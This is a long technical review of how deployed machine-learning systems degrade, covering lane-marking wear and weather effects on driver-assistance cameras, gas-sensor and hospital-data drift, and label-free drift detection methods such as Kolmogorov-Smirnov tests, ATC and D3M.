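On a wet road, water covers the glass beads in lane markings, so less headlight light returns to the car, and the road surface reflects signs and lamps. Biermeier and colleagues found that at night, the average camera contrast of flat lines fell from 5.0 on a dry road to 1.2 on a wet one, while that of structured lines fell only from 4.9 to 4.0. Water also blurred the edges of the lines, and reflected signs created false edges. For both types of line, lidar contrast fell sharply and could no longer be predicted from retroreflectivity measured on a dry road.

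Rain at night reduces detection most for worn lines. *Optimizing Lane Departure Warning System towards AI-Centered Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tested white lines under simulated rain. By day, the system recognised every line, even in rain of 40 mm an hour. On a dry road at night, it recognised 90% of lines with brightness values of 142 and 104, and more than 90% of brighter ones. Rain of 20 mm an hour reduced recognition to 70% at 142 and 50% at 104. At 40 mm an hour, recognition fell below 50% at 142 and below 30% at 104. The system can therefore miss a line in rain at night even if it usually recognises that line when the road is dry.

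In *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure* (2024), Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues tested open-source driver-assistance software on an Austrian proving ground with a rain simulator and a bright lamp. They measured Michelson contrast in the software's own video and compared it with how often the software detected the lines. The table shows the results in the test area.

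| Condition | Contrast, flat line | Detection | Contrast, structured line | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, dry | 0.59 | 87% | 0.66 | 84% |
| Dusk, glare, dry | 0.24 | 81% | 0.18 | 77% |
| Day, rain | 0.06 | 71% | 0.09 | 81% |
| Dusk, glare, rain | 0.03 | 53% | 0.02 | 39% |
| Night, glare, wet road | 0.02 | 56% | 0.08 | 87% |

Contrast can fall a lot before detection drops much. Between the first two rows, the flat line lost more than half its contrast, but its detection rate fell only six points. Even at a contrast of 0.02, where the line is about 4% brighter than the road, the software found it more than half the time. In the poor-visibility conditions, the correlation between contrast and detection was 0.85 for flat lines and 0.42 for structured ones, but each figure is based on five conditions, too few to rule out chance. Certad and colleagues could not identify a minimum contrast,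 which they attribute to the software using edges and other road features at the same time.

The test compared two types of marking rather than different degrees of wear, so it shows the effect of low contrast but not how much wear causes it. Two of the paper's four authors work for a marking manufacturer, and the paper recommends making structured markings mandatory. Structured lines also did better on wet roads in the German measurements, but the two studies have an author in common.

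Glare is harder to fix with better paint, because the light can overwhelm the camera. In Sweden, Lundkvist and Fors (2010) tested the lane departure warning of a Volvo S80. *Using ADAS to Future-Proof Roads* reports that the system detected about 99% of lines on main roads by day but as few as 50% when the sun was low. Current cars still have trouble with rain. In a recording from *OpenLKA* (2025), a production car drifted more than a metre to the right in a sudden downpour. In an older closed-course test by the motoring association AAA, cars with lane keeping left their lane 69% of the time in simulated rain, according to FenderBender's *ADAS features can struggle to 'see' in bad weather* (2021).

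### Why the studies disagree

The published limits vary widely, even after conversion to the simple ratio.

| Test | Conditions | Suggested minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Lundkvist and Fors, Volvo S80 | Dry night | Retroreflectivity 70, contrast 4.7 |
| Lundkvist and Fors, Volvo S80 | Wet night | Retroreflectivity 20, contrast 4.0 |
| Lundkvist and Fors, Volvo S80 | Day | Contrast 1.08 |
| Babić and colleagues, Mobileye 630 | Dry night | Retroreflectivity 55 (medium confidence) or 88 (high) |
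| *Using ADAS to Future-Proof Roads*, 2018 car | Dry night | Contrast 2.74 (motorway) or 8 (county roads) |
| Certad and colleagues, open-source software | Rain, glare, dry night | None found |

The Norwegian study, *Using ADAS to Future-Proof Roads*, appears to conflict most with the Croatian one. It concludes that retroreflectivity has very little effect on detection and that contrast matters more. Much of this conclusion comes from the units used to report the effects. By day, one extra unit of retroreflectivity multiplies the odds of detection by only 1.003, but a worn line and a fresh one can differ by 100 units or more, and a 100-unit difference multiplies the odds by about 1.35. One unit of contrast multiplies the odds by about 1.7, but the instrument's contrast scale only runs from 0 to 1. Raising the simple contrast ratio from 2.74 to 8 adds 0.24 on that scale, which raises the odds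 by only about 14%. On these figures, retroreflectivity matters at least as much as contrast by day. The night results are mixed, because the model associates brighter lines on county roads with fewer detections.

Speed had by far the strongest effect in the Norwegian model. The researchers attribute this to the way their instrument collected data, but a simpler explanation may be that the warning system only switched on at about 56 to 57 km/h. The best speed cut-off fell in that range on both kinds of road, by day and at night. (The Connecticut team assumed that its cars' systems were active from 61 km/h.) The car registered the right-hand line in only 31% of the motorway data by day and 16% of the county-road data at night. If many of the missing readings came from an inactive system, they would hide much of the effect of worn paint.

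The studies agree better when day and night results are considered separately. In the Norwegian data, retroreflectivity and contrast both distinguished detected lines from undetected ones better at night than by day. The German camera images show the same pattern.

Some of the remaining disagreement arises because studies covered narrow ranges of wear, and a study can't find the point where detection fails if few of its lines have reached it. The German lines, for example, were all too bright by day. Their lowest reading was 124, while the Swedish test put its daytime limit at about 65 on the same measure. The Connecticut paint started at 50 to 100, where the Croatian data suggest detection problems begin, but only one site was compared in detail.

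The detection systems also differ, and some use more than paint. In Connecticut, one car treated a pavement joint as a lane line, and another system detected a raised kerb where there was no marking. On a worn road, a kerb that runs alongside the lane can help, but a joint that crosses the lane at an angle can mislead the system. A system that uses these cues may also keep working as the paint fades and then fail where the kerb ends, so the danger from the same wear can vary from street to street. Nayak, Pike and Rathinam (2022), in *Effect of Pavement Markings on Machine Vision Used in ADAS Functions*, noted that no standard existed for judging either lane markings or the algorithms that detect them. Without one, each team chooses its own measure of success, and the result for the same line can differ depending on whether the team uses a confidence grade, a dashboard icon or the contrast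 of an image.

### Does detection fail gradually or suddenly?

As markings wear, their contrast in the camera image falls gradually, but detection on dry roads seems to stay nearly level and then drop. In the German data, night-time contrast fell roughly in step with retroreflectivity. In Croatia, the median distance at which the camera could follow the line was between 43 and 44 metres for every band of retroreflectivity above 100, and 22 metres below 100. The level part is well supported, with more than 1,600 intervals. The drop is less certain because over half of the intervals below 100 were the ambiguous zeros, so the data show a change below 100 but not how steep it is.

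Detection on a single stretch of road may become intermittent before it fails completely. When Vehicle 5 drove Route 2A repeatedly with the old paint, it missed lines in different places each time. On such a road, the share of passes on which a car loses the line rises over time, with no clear date of failure. The change looks even smoother across a whole network because roads wear out at different times. Detection across a network can also improve quickly. *Prioritizing Roadway Pavement Marking Maintenance Using Lane Keep Assist Sensor Data* reports that the share of Indiana interstate lanes with both lines detected rose from 80.2% in 2020 to 92.3% in 2021.

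A deployer who counts only missed lines in dry weather would therefore get little warning. Tracking failures on wet nights should give more. The example line that starts at 300 and loses just under 4% a month falls to 142 at about month 20, 104 at month 28, 88 at month 32 and 55 at month 45. If the results above applied to a single system, it would miss three lines in ten in moderately heavy rain at month 20, a year before its confidence began to slip on dry nights. The drop from high to medium confidence would then give about another year of warning. These dates combine results from different cameras and are only illustrative, but it is plausible that detection would suffer first on wet nights, then confidence would fall on dry nights, and finally detection would fail on dry nights too.

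The dashboard often misses these signs. Yang and colleagues identified stretches of driving in which the separate system's confidence stayed low, and in half of them the dashboard never showed "not detected". When the dashboard gave no such warning and the driver was not steering, the car moved sideways about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the two systems agreed. Where a maker records an internal confidence grade, it should reveal wear earlier than the dashboard icon.

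How much wear causes trouble for current cars remains unknown. Wang and colleagues (2025) and Yang and colleagues studied recent production models, but they judged the condition of the markings from video, not with a retroreflectometer. The Connecticut study tested production cars on measured lines in 2022 and 2023, but it relied on the cars' dashboards to judge detection and compared worn with fresh paint in detail at only one site. Most other tests with instruments used an older car or camera, research software or image analysis alone. Newer systems may tolerate more wear, or they may rely more on other features of the road, which would hide the wear for longer. To find out, researchers would need to drive current cars repeatedly over the same measured lines as the lines age, on dry and wet nights.

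## How much accuracy have deployed systems lost outside road transport?

Measured losses outside road transport range from almost nothing to nearly all of a system's skill. A gas classifier that nobody updated fell from 74% accuracy to 18% in about a year, while a hospital model that predicts deaths lost little or nothing over successive half-years. Nearly all the evidence comes from replays, in which researchers train a model on the early part of a long record and test it on the later part without updating it. A replay measures what an untouched system would have lost, but a real deployer might have noticed the problem and intervened.

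### Three years with the same gas sensors

Gas sensor data track the same instruments as they age, whereas most of the road studies compared different lines at one moment. *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (Vergara, Vembu and colleagues, 2012) reports 13,910 measurements from one array of 16 metal-oxide sensors exposed to six gases over 36 months. Each sensor's resistance changes when gas reacts with its surface, and software identifies the gas from the pattern across the array. Because the team tightly controlled the operating conditions, changes in the pattern for the same gas come mostly from the sensors. Their surfaces slowly reorganise with age, and residues of earlier gases bind to them (poisoning).

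*Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* (2015) gives results for a support vector machine, a standard classifier, under two regimes, and for Vergara and colleagues' method, which combines several classifiers.

| Months | Measurements | Trained once, on months 1–2 | Retrained on the preceding period only | Combined classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–10 | 1,244 | 74% | 74% | 74% |
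| 11–13 | 1,586 | 61% | 88% | 88% |
| 14–15 | 161 | 51% | 90% | 93% |
| 16 | 197 | 18% | 56% | 94% |
| 17–20 | 2,300 | 28% | 43% | 69% |
| 21 | 3,613 | 29% | 84% | 70% |
| 22–23 | 294 | 20% | 92% | 91% |
| 24 and 30 | 470 | 34% | 63% | 77% |
| 36 | 3,600 | 34% | 23% | 65% |

Random guessing among six gases scores about 17%. By month 16 the frozen classifier scored worse than always answering "ammonia", which would have scored 32% that month. Its accuracy then fluctuated without recovering. Some of the drop came from the classifier rather than the sensors. A variant that adapts to each new period's readings scored 75% in month 16, so those readings still contained enough information to tell the gases apart in most cases. By month 36 this variant scored only 42%.

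Retraining on recent data helped on average (68% against 39%), but it failed badly twice. The first failure, in months 17–20, was partly due to a gap in the training data. The record contains no toluene from month 11 to month 16, so a classifier trained on month 16 could not recognise it, and toluene made up a fifth of the measurements in the next period. The second failure followed a five-month break in recording. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (Schaller, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experimenters left this gap deliberately to let the sensors become contaminated. After it, the classifier trained on months 24 and 30 did worse than the one trained on months 1 and 2. This is the closest thing to a sudden loss in the record, but there are no measurements from the gap to show how quickly the contamination built up.

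Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) repeated the main result in *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*. They trained a small neural network on the first two months of data, and its accuracy averaged 38.7% over the later periods, almost the same as the support vector machine's 38.9%. When they added each period to the training data as it arrived, the average rose to 89%, with 77% at month 36. Keeping the old data therefore seems to matter as much as adding new data.

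Easier tests give smaller losses. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) trained classifiers on nine of the ten periods and tested them on the remaining one. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 89%. For most periods, the training data included later measurements, which no deployer would have. Schaller and colleagues argue that ordinary cross-validation, which mixes measurements from all periods, overstates performance for a similar reason.

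Drift can even raise a test score. Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, examined another dataset by Vergara's group, with 18,000 wind tunnel recordings made over 16 months. The experimenters had recorded each gas in a separate period, so the sensors' resting level indicated when a recording was made and therefore which gas was used. A classifier identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy from the first tenth of a second of each recording, 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel. On a subset of three gases, with the resting level subtracted, accuracy after the gas arrived was only a little above 60%.

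Researchers disagree about how well a few fresh labels restore accuracy. Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, note that operators often recalibrate with labelled samples because this restores performance reliably. The 2015 paper supports this, since its method averaged 81% accuracy with only 20 labelled measurements from each new period. Kim and colleagues gave their network labels for a fifth of each period, usually far more than 20 measurements, and reached only 48%. They tested on the last measurements of each period, which is closer to real use, but the methods also differ, so the two results don't show how much labelling a deployer needs.

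Newer sensors still drift. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, measured three substances with a commercial 62-sensor device over 12 months. The sensors' readings in clean air varied by 0.4% to 1.2% in the short term but by 26% to 41% over the year (standard deviation as a share of the mean). The two kinds of variation were almost uncorrelated, so a sensor that gives steady readings on its first day may still drift badly. The dataset does not include the accuracy of any classifier, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a system built on these sensors would lose.

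### Ageing instruments or changing surroundings?

The Vergara team held the surroundings steady, but outdoors an instrument's errors also change with the weather. Yang, Bohlin and Oechtering (2024), in *Environmental Variation or Instrumental Drift?*, separated the two using low-cost carbon dioxide sensors that stood next to a high-accuracy reference instrument in Dübendorf, Switzerland, from 2017 to 2019. They had enough data for 12 of the 18 sensors. Each sensor shines infrared light through the air and works out the gas concentration from the light that gets through. If *I* is the light signal, *T* the temperature and *Y* the true concentration, then

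P(*T*, *Y*, *I*) = P(*T*, *Y*) × P(*I* | *T*, *Y*)

The first factor depends on the surroundings and the second on the instrument. To isolate the instrument's effect, the researchers resampled each month's data to the same even mix of temperatures (0 to 20 °C) and concentrations (400 to 500 parts per million), then recalculated the error.

The correction made little difference in most months but a large one in the two winters. The sensors' largest monthly discrepancies averaged 23.2 parts per million, about 5% of the concentrations in question. An operator who ignored the weather could mistake the effect of a cold month for a failing sensor, or miss real ageing in a mild month. The sensors also aged differently from one another, which is a reason not to apply one correction to a whole fleet.

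According to Yang, Bohlin and Oechtering, calibrating a sensor for rare, extreme weather can make it less accurate in normal weather, while ageing calls for a correction that changes over time. The sensors' calculation did not include humidity, so the method for separating weather effects from ageing counts any effect of humidity as ageing. The method also depends on a trusted reference instrument, and few roads or hospitals have an equivalent.

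### Patients, procedures and scanners

Hospital data may change even when the instruments work properly, because the patients or the paperwork change. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient in general internal medicine would die within 14 days. They then tested it on each following half-year and found little or no loss of accuracy. Probably neither the mix of patients nor the link between their condition and their risk changed much.

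In the same study, researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients outside that range. Performance fell clearly as that share rose. The researchers created this shift artificially, and a real hospital's patients would age much more slowly, but the result illustrates why time is a poor predictor of loss. A model can stay accurate for years while the patient population is stable, then fail as soon as the hospital opens a geriatric ward.

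Changes in procedure tend to take effect on a specific date. In October 2015, US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, the next version of the international diagnosis codes. The same illness then appeared in the records under a different code, and clinical models performed worse even though the patients and machines had not changed.

Camelyon17 is a medical imaging benchmark in which models look for cancer in microscope slides of lymph nodes. Models do worse on slides from hospitals outside their training data because laboratories stain tissue and capture images differently. A hospital could face a similar shift as soon as it changes its scanner or stain. But the benchmark only compares hospitals, so it doesn't measure how fast accuracy falls as one scanner ages.

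The remedy depends on the cause. Technicians can clean, recalibrate or replace a worn sensor, but they will have to repeat this as sensors age. A new coding system requires translating old codes to new ones, or retraining once when enough new records exist. A new group of patients requires training data about those patients, and recalibrating the equipment would not help.

### Do most models degrade with time?

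The broadest evidence comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), who found in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* that 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse with age. They tested four common types of model, from linear regression to a neural network, on 32 datasets covering daily temperature and humidity in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the share prices of 11 companies.

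For every combination, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random start date *t*₀, trained the model on the preceding year and tested it on data from a random number of days later, d*T*. The measure of ageing was the ratio of the later error to the starting error:

*E*(d*T*) = MSE(*t*₀ + d*T*) / MSE(*t*₀)

MSE is the mean squared error, so a ratio of 2 means that the typical error has grown by about 41%.

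Some models' errors rose gradually, some rose and fell in a yearly cycle, and others stayed low for a year or more and then shot up. In some cases the median error barely moved while the gap between good and bad predictions widened, which an average would hide. Some models, including one for patient waiting times and one for the weather, did not decline for several years. On the same weather data, a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated, while a linear regression held steady. Simpler models may sometimes last longer, but one comparison can't establish that.

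The 91% figure doesn't indicate the typical loss, because Vela and colleagues do not state how large a rise in error they counted as degradation. The TabPFN study set a threshold for degradation and found half of its shifts harmless.

Airports and shares also account for 26 of the 32 datasets. The same storms and airlines affect many airports, and share prices move with the same market, so the 128 combinations amount to far fewer independent tests.

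The error ratio can also rise when a model is no worse in any useful sense. Suppose a share price doubles from $50 to $100 and the model's forecasts are always about 2% off. The typical error grows from $1 to $2, so the ratio, which uses squared errors, is 4. *Tracking Adaptation Time*, by Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, notes that when accuracy declines, the model may be failing to adapt or the data may have become harder to predict.

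The choice of data probably both lowered and raised the measured loss. Vela and colleagues left out any dataset with abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, which removed some of the worst cases. They also kept only combinations of model and dataset that predicted well at the start, which favours models whose accuracy had room to fall. They trained each model on a single year of data and never retrained it, so a company that refits its share-price model every week would see little of this loss.

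Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift in the data cannot fully explain. Their results show that two models can respond very differently to the same drift. But a frozen model is a fixed function, so its average error can change only through drift. The researchers checked for abrupt changes only in the quantity to be predicted, and waiting times can look stable while the reasons for the waits change.

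## How can a deployer see harmful drift without knowing the right answers?

A deployer without labels can detect a change in the inputs, and can estimate its effect on accuracy if the right answer for each input has stayed the same. If only the right answers change, no method can detect the change without labels. In practice, the main difficulty is that many input changes are harmless, so a drift alarm alone is weak evidence that accuracy has declined.

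### Tests on the inputs

A two-sample test compares recent data with a **reference window**, an earlier stretch of data from when the system worked well. It produces a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. The deployer raises an alarm when the *p*-value falls below a threshold such as 0.05. The threshold sets the **false alarm rate**. At 0.05, about one comparison in 20 will trigger an alarm when nothing has changed.

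The **Kolmogorov-Smirnov test** suits a single number, such as the contrast of the lane line in each image:

*D* = maxₓ |*F*₀(*x*) − *F*₁(*x*)|

Here *F*₀(*x*) and *F*₁(*x*) are the shares of old and new readings at or below *x*. Suppose the share of lines with a contrast below 0.3 has risen from 20% to 30%, and the gap between *F*₀ and *F*₁ is widest at that point. Then *D* is 0.10. With 500 images in each window, any *D* above about 0.086 triggers an alarm at the 5% threshold, so the test detects the wear. With 100 images the limit is 0.19, and the same wear would not trigger an alarm. With 100,000 images the limit is 0.006, and a cloudy week could trigger one.

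The **population stability index**, common in credit scoring, sorts readings into bins and compares the old share *p*ᵢ of each bin with the new share *q*ᵢ:

PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

Suppose the shares of painted lines with high, medium and low contrast move from 80%, 15% and 5% to 70%, 20% and 10%. The population stability index is 0.06, which the usual rule of thumb treats as stable because it is below 0.1, even though low-contrast lines have become twice as common. The index also doesn't distinguish worsening from improvement, so if repainting reversed the change, the score would again be 0.06.

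For inputs with many features, Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the guide to an open-source monitoring library, describes testing each feature separately and then correcting for the number of tests. With 100 features and a threshold of 0.05, about five would raise false alarms at every check, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each feature to 0.0005. When features move together, as they often do, this correction can make the false alarm rate up to 100 times lower than intended, and the tests miss small drifts.

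Separate tests also miss changes in how features combine. Suppose that half of a fleet's trips used to take place at night and half on wet roads, with no link between the two. Later, every wet trip happens at night and every dry one by day. Each feature still splits evenly, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for each is zero. **Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) compares whole cases instead:

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

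Here *x* and *x*′ are random old cases, *y* and *y*′ are random new ones, and *k* measures the similarity of two cases, which is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 for very different ones. If the two windows have the same distribution, the terms cancel. In the example, with each feature coded as 0 or 1 and a standard bell-shaped *k*, MMD² is 0.039. To judge whether that could be due to chance, the software shuffles cases between the windows many times and counts how often the shuffled value is at least as large.

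Even a small greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 values, too many for a direct comparison. Engineers therefore pass each image through a neural network that condenses it into a shorter list of learned features, and compute MMD on those. Seldon recommends training that network on data outside the reference window, because otherwise the test may become too sensitive. But the test can't detect a change in anything the network discards. If the network learned to recognise road signs, its features might hardly change while the lane paint fades.

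### Tests on the model's outputs

The same tests work on the model's answers, which are far fewer than its inputs. A deployer can compare the old and new mix of predicted classes, or the probabilities behind them. Another option is to compare the model's uncertainty, for example its entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

A lane detector that assigns 90% to "line" and 10% to "no line" has an entropy of 0.33, while a 60/40 split gives 0.67. If entropies rise across a whole district, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on them will trigger an alarm. New billboards beside the road change the images, but they won't affect this test unless they also change the model's probabilities.

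Output tests miss harmful drift when the answers become wrong but keep their usual mix. If a lane detector starts labeling tar seams as lines with 95% confidence, about as often as it used to label paint, its outputs look the same as before. Output tests can also raise a false alarm when the correct answers change. A fleet that moves to unmarked rural roads will correctly get more "no line" answers.

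### Estimating accuracy from confidence or disagreement

Other methods estimate accuracy directly, without testing whether anything has changed. Suppose a model was right on 92% of old labelled cases, with an average confidence of 96%, and its average confidence on new cases is 90%. The simplest method, average confidence, takes the 90% as the estimate. Difference of confidences subtracts the six-point fall in confidence from the old accuracy, giving 86%.

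*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces average thresholded confidence (ATC). This method finds the confidence level that 92% of the old cases exceed, matching the model's 92% accuracy on those cases. If 83% of the new cases exceed that level, the estimated accuracy is 83%. A fourth method trains two models on the same data from different random starting points and uses the share of new cases on which they disagree as the estimated error rate. If they disagree on 12% of cases, the estimated accuracy is 88%.

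Garg and colleagues compared these estimates with the true accuracy on images and text. The table shows the average error in percentage points after the models' confidence was adjusted on old data.

| Method | ImageNet objects in other image collections | Satellite images | New kinds of object (worst benchmark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.0 | 12.8 | 29.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 5.8 | 4.5 | 29.3 |
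| Disagreement of two models | 6.2 | 5.7 | 29.6 |
| ATC | 0.8 | 2.7 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in almost every case, but its estimate was still off by 18 points when the new images showed kinds of objects missing from the training data. Deployers are most likely to need the estimate in that situation.

A model's raw confidence is usually too high, so engineers adjust it using old labelled data. The standard method divides the model's raw scores by a "temperature" before converting them to probabilities. For example, scores of 3 and 0 give 95% confidence, but dividing them by 2 first lowers it to 82%. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, argue that one adjustment for all classes is not enough, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts each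 class separately and combines several measures of confidence. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, it reduced the error in performance estimates by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in segmentation, which labels images pixel by pixel.

MOVAL also estimates measures other than accuracy, such as the share of real cases the model finds, which matters when one class is rare.

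All these estimates depend on the relation between confidence and correctness staying the same. Garg and colleagues use a simplified classifier to show how that can fail. The classifier uses one reliable cue and one that only tends to accompany the right answer, as a kerb tends to run alongside a lane line. If the second cue becomes less reliable, ATC still estimates accuracy correctly. If the strongest values of the reliable cue disappear, ATC can overestimate accuracy. Fading paint removes the strongest contrasts first, so if lane detectors behave like this classifier, ATC would overestimate their accuracy on the worst roads.

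Estimating error from disagreement between models has a similar weakness. Two models trained on the same data often learn the same shortcuts. If both follow the tar seam, they agree and the estimated error stays low.

### Why an input alarm is weak evidence

A lane line that wears from a retroreflectivity of 300 to 150 looks clearly different at night, but in the Croatian road test the camera followed lines about equally far at both levels. A test of the inputs alone would correctly report drift, but the deployer would find nothing wrong. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) attributes this problem to the design of such tests, which do not use the classifier and so respond to any change in the data.

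Suppose an operator checks 100 road districts, and the inputs have changed in 40 of them but accuracy has fallen in only five. A perfect drift test raises 40 alarms, and 35 of them are for districts where the system works as well as before. Collecting more data makes the ratio worse because the test detects smaller changes. After a few months, staff may stop investigating the alarms, including the five that matter.

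### How D3M tries to separate harmful drift from harmless drift

D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), a three-step method that Nguyen and colleagues tested on hospital records, raises an alarm only when plausible alternative models start to disagree with the deployed one.

1. **Train.** Engineers train the model with a special last layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. They can then draw thousands of slightly different versions of the model without training each one.
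2. **Calibrate.** They draw a batch of *m* old cases that the model did not train on and compare 5,000 sampled versions with the model's main answers. For version *k*, the disagreement rate is the share of cases where its answer *ŷ*ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ differs from the main answer *ȳ*ᵢ, and D3M keeps the highest rate:

   *φ* = maxₖ (1/*m*) Σᵢ 1[*ŷ*ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ *ȳ*ᵢ]

Repeating this with 1,000 batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
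3. **Deploy.** They compute *φ* for each batch of new, unlabelled cases and raise an alarm if it falls in the top 10% of the normal values, or the top share that matches the false alarm rate they chose.

Suppose that with batches of 50 patients, *φ* exceeds 18% in only one in ten calibration rounds. A new batch with a *φ* of 26% would trigger an alarm. Monitoring does not require the original training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep.

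The researchers tested D3M on three public datasets where models are known to do worse on the new data. The heart disease dataset has training data from Cleveland and Hungary and new patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. CIFAR-10.1 contains newly collected photos that resemble those in an older benchmark, and Camelyon17 contains the lymph-node slides. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm on batches of 50 cases, with a false alarm rate of 10%.

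| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Test on the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| MMD with a learned similarity measure | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Classifier trained to tell old data from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |

On the CIFAR photos, three of the methods did about as well as chance, while both disagreement methods caught most of the batches. Detectron did better than D3M on two of the datasets, but it needs the training data and has to retrain models during monitoring. D3M is also unstable, and its detection rate on the heart disease data had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten training runs. With 200 cases, D3M caught at least 99% of the batches on all three datasets.

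These rates probably overstate how well D3M would detect drift in deployment. For each dataset, Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that best detected the known shift, and they excluded runs with too many false alarms on old data. A deployer can repeat the false-alarm check but has no sample of future drift for choosing the settings.

The hospital records are a better test of whether D3M ignores harmless drift. They cover more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, with about 900 features each. In the half-years when accuracy held steady, D3M raised few alarms at a 5% setting, fewer than the other methods did. In the test that added patients over 85, accuracy fell and all the methods raised alarms. This drift was hard to miss, because these patients were about nine times as likely to die within 14 days as the younger ones.

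The theory behind D3M assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same. If so, a decline in accuracy always means that some model at least as accurate on the old data disagrees more with the deployed one on the new data, since a perfect model would. The converse, that such a rise in disagreement means a decline, matters more for avoiding false alarms, but its proof has a gap. The proof requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the distance between the old and new data, defined as the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. But disagreement between two models is itself such an event, so its rise can't exceed that distance. The condition is therefore never met, and the evidence that D3M ignores harmless drift comes only from the experiments.

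D3M can also miss real decline. If the deployed model was already poor, its alternatives disagree a lot even on old data, and harmful drift may not raise the maximum disagreement. The detection rate then stays close to the false alarm rate however many cases the deployer collects. Because each sampled version draws its answers at random from its own probabilities, a model that becomes confidently wrong will produce little disagreement.

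### Which mechanism changed?

An alarm is more useful if the deployer knows what caused it, as the music service with the faulty data pipeline showed. The counterfactual testing of Leest and colleagues recreates both population changes and pipeline faults on old data with known labels:

1. Engineers use the pipeline's own records to find out which operations have changed, such as how often a lookup in the customer table fails or how old the latest activity figures are.
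2. They recreate each fault in the old data. If 60% of recent records lack the customer's age, they delete the age from a random 60% of old records and fill the gap as the live pipeline does.
3. They reweight the old records to match today's customers, using only the variables *A* that the fault did not affect. Each record gets the weight *P*_new(*A*)/*P*_old(*A*).
4. They run the model on the altered records and score it against the old labels.

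Engineers estimate the value of a repair by rerunning the test with one fault undone and comparing the scores. The table shows how far the estimates were, in points out of 100, from the model's real F1 score in tests where the researchers deliberately removed data. The F1 score combines the share of real cases found with the share of flagged cases that are real.

| What the estimate assumes | 12 benchmark datasets | Music service | Loan defaults |
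|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 4.8 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Only the population has changed | 4.0 | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| Only the pipeline has changed | 12.2 | 15.7 | 4.2 |
| Both have changed | 2.6 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

Recreating both changes gave the best estimate for the benchmark datasets and the music service. For loan defaults, assuming that nothing had changed gave a slightly better estimate.

A 12-week simulation of the music service, where labels arrive after 37 days, shows how the test results could guide repairs. In week 6, the customer lookup failed for a large share of records, but fixing it would have helped little. In week 9, correcting a change in currency units would have helped by far the most. The test identified this repair, while a version without reweighting estimated that it would slightly hurt the model. By week 12, restoring the outdated activity figures would have lowered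 the F1 score.

The test also missed the sharpest drop, in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled in a week. That drop was in the original data, and the added faults didn't cause it. Reweighting works only if customers with the same values of *A* still behave as they did, so it can miss a sudden change in behavior. The researchers also added all the faults themselves and mostly assumed that engineers had identified every one. When four faults occurred at once, the estimates got worse with each fault the engineers missed.

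These experiments cover only tabular data, but the distinction also applies to cameras. A scratched lens changes how the camera records a road, while a new rural route changes which roads it records. A car maker could add artificial scratches to a share of its old labelled images and give more weight to the rural ones. It would need to know how many cameras have scratched lenses, which cleaning and inspection records could help establish.

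### Label-free detectors for wireless networks

Some detectors directly indicate when to retrain a model. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them on two tasks, locating a device from the strength of Bluetooth signals and recognising faults in wireless links.

Their first detector, CFPT, has the deployed model label the new data and keeps only answers with at least 90% confidence. A small helper model trains for five rounds on the old labelled data, then five more on the new data with these labels. If its scores in the two phases differ by more than 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, the detector recommends retraining. The second detector, TabAutoDrift, trains two networks on the old labelled data, one of which has first learned the structure of the new data without labels. It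 then compares how well the two networks learn the old task, without using the deployed model's answers.

The table compares them with three older detectors that look for changes in a stream of data.

| Detector | Location: drifts caught (of 10) | Location: false alarms (of 20) | Links: drifts caught (of 5) | Links: false alarms (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabAutoDrift | 9 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| CFPT | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
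| DDM | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| CUSUM | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
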